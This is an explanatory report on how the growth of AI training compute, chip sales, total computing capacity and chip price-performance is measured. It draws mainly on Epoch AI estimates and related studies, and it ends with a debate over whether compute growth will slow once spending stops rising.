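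As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4 times a year gives a largest model of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, and growth of 5 times a year gives 8 × 10²⁵. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. This check is limited because the data behind those rates already included Gemini Ultra. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates would have given projections of about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

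### The current estimate

Epoch AI's latest figure is that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. This is about the same rate as the 2024 study found for language models after mid-2020, although the latest figure covers the top five models at release instead of the top ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, also gives about fivefold a year, but it takes its data from Epoch AI and so is not independent confirmation.

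The 10,000-fold rise since 2020 is larger than the 1,600-fold gap between GPT-3 and Grok 4 because it is measured from the smaller models of early 2020, and GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Compute growing 5-fold a year takes about 5.7 years to rise 10,000-fold.

### Why the median model grew only 35%

The same database can give a rate close to 37% a year. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) looked for a baseline for growth in the compute needs of national AI programs. They used Epoch AI's notable models because the frontier list has at most ten models a year. The median training compute of notable models rose by a factor of 1.35 from 2024 to 2025. The table also shows the growth of the mean and of the largest model, calculated from their figures.

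| Training compute (FLOP) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2023 to 2024 | Growth, 2024 to 2025 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median model | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 48 times | 1.35 times | 8.0 times |
| Mean | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 times | 6.5 times | 4.4 times |
| Largest model | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.76 times | 13 times | 3.2 times |
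| Number of models | 65 | 48 | 37 | | | |

The median is the compute of the middle model when all of them are ranked by compute, so it would not change if Grok 4 had used a hundred times more. The mean depends almost entirely on the largest models. Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 account for almost 90% of the total compute of the 22 models from 2025 in Epoch AI's list. Twelve others used between 1 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and LG, and OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b. A few companies could pay for runs a hundred times larger than that, while many developers trained at about the same scale as the year before.

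A figure for one year is also a poor guide to a trend. From 2023 to 2025, median training compute grew faster than that of the largest model, but from 2024 to 2025 it grew more slowly. Clancy and Naugle attributed the 48-fold jump of 2024 to the rapid rise of language models and set it aside, keeping the 1.35, but both numbers reflect changes in which models entered the sample. The 2023 sample contains many small research models, such as one for peptides that took 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train. In Epoch AI's list for 2025, 21 of the 22 models work with language. A model can count as notable if its paper has over 1,000 citations, which take time to accumulate, so recent small research models are probably missing.

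The median is useful for describing a typical developer of well-known models, but it is the wrong number for the frontier. Clancy and Naugle warn that their choice of data may make their estimates too low.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run, the speed of each chip and the utilization, so its growth factor is the product of their growth factors. Epoch AI measured these four quantities separately for frontier models since 2018. It took models in the top ten at release, excluding those adapted from an existing model, and fitted a line to each quantity.

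| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The shares compare logarithms because the factors multiply. For example, the logarithm of 1.41 is about 27% of the sum of the three logarithms. The three factors multiply to 3.6, while Epoch AI directly estimates that training compute for these models grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. The two figures differ because developers do not report every quantity for every model. For models with all three quantities reported, the product grows by a factor of 4.3 a year. Utilization also seems to have risen, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

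Of the factors that increase training compute, only chip speed grows at close to 37% a year. If developers stopped adding chips and lengthening their runs, training compute would grow by about 41% a year from faster chips alone. The estimate for chip speed is steadier than the others but depends somewhat on the start date, since including 2017 raises it to about 60% a year.

Longer training runs cannot keep supplying a third of the growth for many more years. In Clancy and Naugle's sample, the 13 models from 2025 with a known run length had a median of 1,572 hours, or about 65 days. If run length kept growing by 53% a year, the median run would last about a year by 2029.

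Epoch AI's later *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* analyzes 42 top-five language models and finds that the computing power used in frontier runs grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. This matches the table's growth rates for the number and speed of chips, multiplied together. Multiplying by the earlier rates for longer runs and better utilization gives about 4 times a year, the lower end of the current interval of 4 to 6. The different samples probably explain some of the gap between 4 and 5 times a year, but 5 may also be slightly too high.

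### What closed models do to the estimates for 2025 and 2026

Developers now publish neither the architecture nor the training hardware for many of the most important models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It graded its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of them, and it gave no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

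When a model's training compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. The method also becomes less accurate over time, because newer training methods produce better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models such as o3, which do extra computation when they answer.

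The remaining estimates can change a lot. The mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the later list from Epoch AI has 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much. The later list runs to September 2025 but omits GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and all Gemini models from that year. The largest 2025 models in the data are therefore mostly xAI's, because usable information exists for them.

The missing models may have been smaller than Grok 4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big AI companies put much of their compute in 2025 into experiments with training methods rather than one giant run, and Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If the missing models were smaller, the fivefold trend in 2025 depends largely on one company. If some closed models were larger than Grok 4, the published trend is too low.

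The uncertainty grows with each month without a new disclosure. Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest run had kept growing 5 times a year from there, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. If Grok 4 were still the largest run then, growth since GPT-3 would have averaged only about 3.1 times a year. Even that is far more than 37% a year, but there is little direct evidence that frontier growth has not slowed since 2025.

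Estimates for whole companies avoid part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on compute was growing about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. These figures include the cost of serving users, so they don't show the size of any one training run, but they do show that the budgets that cover training were still growing several-fold a year in late 2026.

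## How the growth of total AI computing capacity is measured

Chip makers publish their revenue but rarely the number of AI chips they sell. To measure the world's total AI computing capacity, analysts estimate how many chips each company has sold, convert them to H100-equivalents and add them up. Most published growth rates for the total come from one such count, Epoch AI's database of chip sales since 2022.

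### From revenue to numbers of chips

Nvidia sells the most AI chips and reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using remarks Nvidia executives make when presenting results, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. For the first quarter of 2025, this gives about $19.3 billion in revenue from the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip. At about $37,000 each, that is about 521,000 chips, with a range of 444,000 to 609,000.

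Prices are the weak point of this measurement because Nvidia doesn't publish a price list for these chips. Reported prices for the H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, and Epoch AI assumes an average of about $31,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals almost agree, but the estimate has too many Hopper chips and too few Blackwell chips. Because a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the estimate is almost 0.9 million H100-equivalents too low. Most of that shortfall is in 2025, so the estimated growth is probably slightly too low.

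Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips and related equipment in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google probably bought around 90% of those, for about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the parts. It gets about $12,000 for the TPU v7, the newest model in its data. One research firm puts the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

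The largest known error was in an estimate of Amazon's chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, partly by combining satellite data on two large data centers with guesses about their share of the total. A month later, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that number. Huawei's sales are also uncertain. Outside estimates for 2025 range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to about 800,000, which Epoch AI uses. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

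### Adding up different chips

To convert a chip to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. By this method, a million TPU v7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The choice of number format usually matters little, because most chips speed up by the same factor as the H100 when they use shorter numbers. One exception is the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, which counts as 0.26 of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but about 0.35 in 16-bit.

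Most of the estimates have a 90% interval of about 1.5 times in either direction. An error of that size greatly affects the estimated level of capacity, but it distorts the growth rate only if the error changes over time. For example, Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports a programming mistake that set Nvidia's prices too high for 2024 and 2025, which made the estimates of chips sold in those years too low.

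Epoch AI estimates that the companies it tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. The January 2026 count of more than 15 million was made before full results for the last quarter of 2025 were available. Chips from other companies, such as Meta, Microsoft, Intel and the startup Cerebras, probably add less than 10% to the total.

### The estimate of 3.3 times a year

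Epoch AI estimated growth by fitting a log-linear trend to the H100-equivalents that companies bought in each quarter since 2022. It found growth of 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every six to eight months. Despite Epoch AI's wording, this is the growth rate of quarterly purchases, not of the total stock.

Some of the estimated growth comes from better coverage. The data for Nvidia start in 2022 and those for Google late that year, but those for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024. Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal because these three companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its own data, they made up about 9% of everything sold up to then, but about 25% of the computing speed sold in the first quarter of 2024, which is the relevant share for a trend fitted to quarterly sales.

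The table shows third-quarter sales for each year, summed from Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, with and without the companies that joined in 2024.

| Quarter | All companies in the data (H100-equivalents) | Growth on the year before | Nvidia and Google only | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 74,000 | | 74,000 | |
| Q3 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3 times | 394,000 | 5.3 times |
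| Q3 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5 times | 1.02 million | 2.6 times |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9 times | 3.17 million | 3.1 times |

Across all companies, growth seems to slow between the last two years, from 3.5 to 2.9 times. For Nvidia and Google, it speeds up from 2.6 to 3.1 times, so the apparent slowdown comes from the new entries. The data also still include the old estimate for Amazon, which was too high.

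The estimate also depends on whether the first and last quarters are included. Epoch AI had only partial data for the first quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025. A line through all 16 quarters gives growth of about 3.4 times a year, and a line through the 14 complete ones gives about 3.9. Both rates are within the published interval, but the difference between these annual multiples is about 0.5, which is larger than the 0.37 difference between 37% annual growth and no growth.

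### The slowdown after 2023

In October 2026, Epoch AI published separate rates for 2023 and the years since. Capacity grew sixfold in 2023, led by sales of Nvidia's new H100, and has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. One sixfold year followed by two years at 2.5 times averages 3.3 times a year, so the new figures are consistent with the earlier estimate of 3.3. But that estimate was too low for 2023 and is too high for the period since, so 2.5 is the better starting point for projecting the current trend.

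The signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant. Sales that grew at a constant 2.5 times a year, with the usual ups and downs, could easily have produced the same pattern. By mid-2026 there were only about ten quarterly figures since the start of 2024, and they vary a lot. Steady growth of 2.5 times a year is about 26% a quarter, but in Epoch AI's January estimates, additions rose 43% in the first quarter of 2025, 12% in the second and 28% in the third.

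Some of this variation follows Nvidia's product cycle. Nvidia had started to ship Rubin, its next generation of chips, but recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Broadcom's deliveries to Google doubled in computing speed in the third quarter, which shows how quickly a new chip can end a lull between generations.

The quarterly figures are smoother than actual sales. Nvidia's and Broadcom's financial quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant within each financial quarter and reassigns them to calendar quarters. For Huawei, it divides the 2024 total evenly among the four quarters. This smoothing makes it harder to see exactly when growth changed.

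### Why sales slow before the stock does

A slowdown shows up first in chip sales and takes years to fully affect the growth of the total stock. If a stock of 1 has been growing 2.5-fold a year, it was 0.4 a year ago and has gained 0.6 since. If additions now grow by only 37% a year, next year's additions are 0.6 × 1.37 = 0.82, and the stock grows by 82%, to 1.82.

| Year | Additions | Growth of additions | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock |
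|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 0.60 | 150% | 1.00 | 150% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 37% | 1.82 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.13 | 37% | 2.95 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.54 | 37% | 4.49 | 52% |
| 4 | 2.11 | 37% | 6.60 | 47% |
| 10 | 13.98 | 37% | 50.52 | 38% |

The growth rate of the stock is the year's additions divided by the stock at the start of the year. Additions became large relative to the stock during the boom, so the stock keeps growing quickly for a while after growth in additions slows. In the first slow year, additions equal 82% of the existing stock, and this ratio then falls toward 37% as the stock grows relative to additions. The doubling time of additions rises immediately from 9 months to 26, while the stock's rises from 9 months to only about 14 in the first year.

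The stock can grow by 37% even when sales are flat. If companies kept buying chips equal to 60% of the initial stock each year, the stock would rise by 60% in the first year and 37.5% in the second. So in the first years after a boom, 37% growth in the world's computing capacity would not show that chip purchases were still rising.

The world's stock of AI compute and the amount newly installed grew at similar rates in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024.

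Neither the example nor Epoch AI's totals subtract the chips that companies retire. This makes little difference while growth is fast. AI chips probably last three to six years, and after a long period of 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than four years old would make up less than 3% of all those ever sold. At a steady 37% a year, they would make up about 28%. If the companies in the example replaced all their chips after four years, growth in the stock would be 37% in the fourth year instead of 47%. Measuring capacity in a slower market will therefore require good data on retirements.

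### Clusters and single sites

Other researchers have measured capacity by starting with individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers large clusters of AI chips from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the computing speed of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. The number of chips in a leading cluster and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 each year. Clusters with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, whereas xAI's Colossus has had 200,000. The power needs of leading clusters doubled each year, and their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9.

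The researchers compared their dataset with chip production and sales and estimated that it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. That is a small sample for estimating the total. The low coverage matters less for measuring the trend in the leading clusters, provided that the dataset includes the largest ones, but it may miss some because companies do not always announce their clusters.

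The clusters' growth of 2.5 times a year matches the current growth of capacity additions, but the cluster trend covers the largest machines over six years, including the 2023 boom, while the figure for additions covers all AI chips sold since 2024. A better comparison is an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. By these longer measures, growth of about 2.5 times a year is normal and 2023 was the exception.

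The capacity of the largest data center has grown faster. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened Colossus. Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024. An Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses had 300,000 in June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus had about 760,000 in May 2026.

A single site's capacity is a stock, so its growth should be compared with growth in the world's stock, not growth in additions to it. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's stock grew by a factor of about 2.9 a year from late 2024 to mid-2026. The largest site held about 2% of the world's capacity in September 2024 (Colossus) and slightly more than 2% in May 2026 (Prometheus), so it grew only a little faster than the total.

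The trend covers less than two years, and the record for the largest site has risen in large jumps as it passed between a handful of sites. Growth may soon slow. If the record doubled every seven months from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, it would reach about 6 million in January 2028. In mid-2026, the largest site Epoch AI listed for January 2028 was Meta's Hyperion, with a planned 3.7 million. Companies may yet announce larger sites or expand existing ones, but they would have to do so soon to keep up the trend.

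The record for electrical power at one site has doubled every ten months, or grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing speed has grown faster, by a factor of about 3.3 a year, because newer chips do more work per watt.

### How the measure of performance changes the rate

All of these figures count arithmetic operations per second. That suits training, where the total number of operations is what matters, but it can be misleading for inference, where a chip often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. It can be especially misleading for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and must process a long record of earlier steps each time.

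Epoch AI's Jason Li estimated that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, a figure listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in November 2026. Peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures compare all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier. The doubling time is therefore about 5.5 months by the first measure and 8.7 months by the second.

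The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Li's index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. In the standard task, a model already holds 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones for each request. The result depends on a chip's memory capacity, how fast it can read and write that memory, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, as well as its arithmetic speed.

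Nvidia's newer chips improve much more on this index than in raw speed. A GB300, which is a Blackwell chip paired with an Nvidia processor, handles eight times as much as an H200, although its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as high. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak speed but about 73% of its agent capacity. Most of the gap between 2.6 and 4.6 times therefore comes from newer chips replacing the previous generation.

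The 90% range for the growth in agent capacity, 4.2 to 5.1 times, reflects only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies have bought, not the possibility that the index overrates some chips. In a test with Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, a GB300 reached about half the throughput that the index predicts. Growth would still be 4.6 times if all chips fell short by half, but lower if only the newest ones did.

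Even by this measure, growth should slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Because additions are growing more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth rate has to fall, as in the example above. The next hardware gain is also smaller. By Epoch AI's index, a chip on Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin platform handles about 2.2 times as much as a GB300, while a GB300 handles eight times as much as an H200.

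### Chips sold and chips running

Sales data show what companies have bought, but a chip does no work until it is installed in a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for use, whether or not they are running. Company announcements can be unclear about whether chips are installed. When Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", it could have meant that they were running or only that they had arrived. The two large sites Amazon built for Anthropic had about 1 million running at the end of 2025, and the rest may have been in other data centers or in storage.

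Counting chips at individual sites avoids some of this uncertainty, because satellite images and building permits show whether a data center is finished. But by September 2026, Epoch AI's site data covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites.

A constant delay between the sale of a chip and its use lowers running capacity but not its growth rate. If the stock of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each chip takes six months to enter service, running capacity is always about 63% of the stock sold, so it also grows 2.5-fold a year. A lengthening delay reduces growth. If the delay rose from three months to nine over a single year, running capacity would grow by only 58% that year, while the stock of chips sold still grew 2.5-fold. Shortages of power or finished buildings could therefore slow the growth of running capacity for some time before chip sales changed.

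## How far better chips alone can carry compute growth

Companies add computing capacity by buying chips, so the speed they add in a year is the product of two numbers:

capacity additions = spending on chips × price-performance.

Growth factors multiply in the same way. If spending doubles and a dollar buys 1.37 times as much speed, additions grow 2.74-fold. If spending only keeps up with inflation, its growth factor is 1, and additions grow as fast as price-performance. Such a budget can therefore buy 37% more computing speed every year if speed per dollar improves by 37% a year, which means the same speed has to become about 27% cheaper each year. If speed per dollar improves by only 30%, spending has to grow by about 5% a year to make up the difference.

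Recent growth in AI compute has come much more from higher spending than from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that, in 2025 dollars, companies spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase. Price-performance rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so companies bought about 40 times as much computing speed per quarter. With constant spending, they would have bought 2.5 times as much.

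The contribution of better chips has grown, though. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, quarterly spending rose 2.5-fold and price-performance 1.4-fold. Over the next year, spending rose 1.6-fold and price-performance 1.8-fold.

### Estimates from release prices

The 2.1-year doubling time for price-performance in Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study comes from 33 machine-learning chips. The researchers adjusted each chip's release price for inflation and spread it over two years of use. For chips that customers could only rent, such as Google's TPUs, they used the July 2023 price on Google's cloud and assumed a 40% profit margin. The range for the doubling time is 1.6 to 2.9 years, or growth of 27% to 54% a year. For a much larger set of general GPUs, price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, or grew by 32% a year.

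Counting only 32-bit arithmetic makes some chips look better for AI than they are. By that measure, the best value in the study was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, but Nvidia's RTX 4090, also a consumer card, has about ten times the price-performance in 4-bit arithmetic.

Chips also became much faster by switching to shorter numbers, but designers can make that switch only once. With tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, the chips in the study were on average about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That gain equals about seven years of progress at the study's pace of one doubling in speed every 2.3 years.

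Estimates that include the equipment around the chip show slower growth. Epoch AI reported that leading AI chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year, based on the inflation-adjusted price per GPU of an eight-GPU Nvidia server when each GPU was released. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* implies nearly the same rate. It found that the speed of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost, which includes network switches, grew 1.9-fold, so speed per dollar grew about 32% a year.

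### Nvidia's data-center chips since 2007

Per-chip progress looks much faster in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which fits log-linear trends to the 102 data-center GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. Speed per chip grew 62% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 51% in 32-bit, compared with the 36% and 28% that the paper quotes from Epoch AI.

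They explain the gap by differences in which chips each study covers and how it treats tensor cores. Epoch AI's data include about 170 devices from several makers, weighted equally however many developers use them, and it fits separate trends to ordinary cores and tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a single trend, switching from ordinary cores to tensor cores as soon as a chip has them. They argue that both types take up the same space on the chip, so a designer can trade one for the other.

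The 62% annual growth rate describes the past fairly, but it includes a one-time jump. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain equals about 14% growth a year. Without it, the 62% would be about 43%.

Another popular figure depends even more on number formats. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that AI chips became 1,000 times faster in eight years, or 138% a year. It compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The B200's figure also assumes that at least half the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. The shorter format accounts for a factor of 4 and the zeros for a factor of 2. Without them the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, and part of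 that came from the introduction of tensor cores.

Speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed, because prices rose too. Release prices grew 14.8% a year, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year (1.62 divided by 1.148) and 32-bit speed per dollar by 31%. Among the fastest chips of each year, prices grew 22.7% a year and 16-bit speed per dollar about 38%. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would add a few points to the growth in speed per dollar. The price data are also incomplete, because Nvidia rarely announces a price for its top chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their price analysis.

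Memory improved far less per dollar. Over the same 18 years, the amount of memory that a dollar buys grew 9% a year and the speed of that memory grew 7.8%. At that rate, the memory speed that a constant budget buys takes more than nine years to double. Work that depends more on memory than on arithmetic, such as running AI agents, could therefore gain much less from constant spending than these headline rates suggest. Recent systems have beaten that trend, partly by linking many chips together, as with the GB300's eightfold gain over the H200 in agent work.

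### What buyers paid

Release prices don't reflect how many chips were sold, but an estimate that Epoch AI published in August 2026 takes sales into account. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them. A log-linear fit to these 12 quarters, covering 24 chips, gives growth of 49% a year after inflation. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45%, which is the rate for a budget that stays flat in ordinary dollars.

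The table compares this estimate with the others. The growth rate for AI supercomputers is the one calculated above from their speed and cost.

| Source | Chips | Price | Performance | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips | Release or rental price, after inflation | 32-bit speed | about 39% |
| Epoch AI, server prices | Leading data-center GPUs | One-eighth of an eight-GPU server, after inflation | Speed per chip | about 30% |
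| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Leading clusters, 2019 to 2025 | Hardware cost, after inflation | 16-bit speed | about 32% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007 to 2025 | Release price, no inflation adjustment | 16-bit speed | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | Same | 32-bit speed | 31% |
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | 24 chips, weighted by spending, 2023 to 2025 | Price paid or cost, after inflation | Speed × bits per number | 49% |

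Most of these estimates fall between 30% and 41%, and the highest covers the shortest period.

Epoch AI's new estimate also mixes two kinds of price. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sell their chips to other companies, so their prices include their profit. Google and Amazon mostly design chips for their own data centers, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but an outside buyer would probably have paid more for the TPU. If Google and Amazon build a larger share of the world's chips, measured price-performance will rise even if no chip gets better.

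Export rules also affected the trend. Nvidia's H20, the chip it made for China, gives less than a third of the performance per dollar of an H100. It accounted for about a tenth of all spending in the first quarter of 2025 and none in the fourth. Average price-performance rose 45% between those two quarters, but only about 33% without the H20.

### Progress in steps

Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then jumped as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it did not rise by a steady 49% a year. In the table, which is calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, 1 is the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price.

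| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell share of spending | Price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q4 2023 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

In the flat period, buyers mostly bought the same chip, the H100. Its price fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raised its performance per dollar by about 8% a year after inflation. Nearly all the rest of the improvement in performance per dollar came from the new generation of chips.

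The step in price-performance was almost over by the end of 2025. It rose only about 2% from the third quarter to the fourth, because most spending already went to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026, so the flat period that followed may have lasted well into 2026.

The 49% is less certain than its interval of 36% to 66% suggests, because the 12 quarters contain only one change of chip generation, and resampling them cannot show how the next one will affect growth. The estimate also depends on the dates chosen. Growth averages about 40% a year from the first quarter to the last, but 61% a year from the end of 2023, when the H100 and H200 accounted for 86% of spending, to the end of 2025.

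If spending stayed constant and chips improved by 6% a year, as they did in the first flat period, compute additions would take about 12 years to double. To keep additions growing by 37% a year through such a period, companies would have to raise spending by about 29% a year.

### From the P100 to the GB300

A comparison across several chip generations also gives growth of about 49% a year. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, and Epoch AI puts its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective after about nine years, and the ninth root of 37 is 1.49.

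The 37 here is a multiple, not a percentage. If chips' cost-effectiveness grew by 37% a year, it would reach only about 17 times its starting level in nine years, and 37 times in about eleven and a half years.

The match with the 2023 to 2025 estimate is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both depend on how Epoch AI rates the GB300. Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Most chips score about the same in every short format, since halving the bits doubles the speed. The B300, the GPU in the GB300, is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 14,000 trillion in 4-bit, about three times as many.

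The B300 scores about 184 times as high as the P100 in 4-bit arithmetic and about 118 times as high in 8-bit, so Epoch AI's "roughly 200" seems to come from the 4-bit speed. With the 8-bit score, the GB300 would be about 21 times as cost-effective as the P100, and growth would be about 41% a year. Using the GB300's 8-bit score in the quarterly data lowers the 49% to about 40%.

The 4-bit speed helps only with work that tolerates such short numbers. For everything else, 40% is probably the better estimate. The gains from shorter formats cannot continue for long, because few bits are left to remove.

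### What happens when budgets stop rising

In 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, used this identity to argue that the growth of training compute will slow sharply. He compared the largest training clusters of 2024 and 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100s cost about $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, including everything around the chips. He expected the 2026 cluster in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. It would be about 11 times as fast for about 5.5 times the money, so price-performance would double in two years, or grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

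At that pace the largest cluster would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2030 figure was out of reach unless AI became much more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, the largest clusters get faster only through better price-performance, and their speed grows by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of about 3.5. He estimated that clusters would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold gain would take about 22 years at 1.4 times a year, until 2050. It would take about 24 years at 37% a year and 19 years at 49%.

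One reply was that chip makers' profits would shrink when demand stopped growing. Nvidia charges far more for a chip than the chip costs to make, so competition could cut prices and give buyers more speed for the same money. Nesov agreed but said this could happen only once. He estimated that the avoidable margin was at most about 60% of the cost of a training cluster. Removing all of it would be worth about 2.8 years of growth at 1.4 times a year. He later estimated Nvidia's margin at about a quarter of the cost of a whole data center, worth less than a year of growth.

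Another reply estimated growth from chip production instead of budgets. The computing speed that the industry can supply each year is the area of silicon it produces multiplied by the speed per square millimeter. If production grows 30% a year in the long run and speed per area grows 20%, supply grows about 55% a year. Nesov reached the same figure by assuming that budgets grow 10% a year and price-performance grows 40%. The two sides therefore disagreed more about spending than about chips. Growth of 55% a year requires either rising spending or faster progress per dollar than most of the estimates above.

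Nesov thought a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base, was more likely than such a smooth rise in spending. He revised his estimated date for the second 2,000-fold gain from 2050 to 2045.

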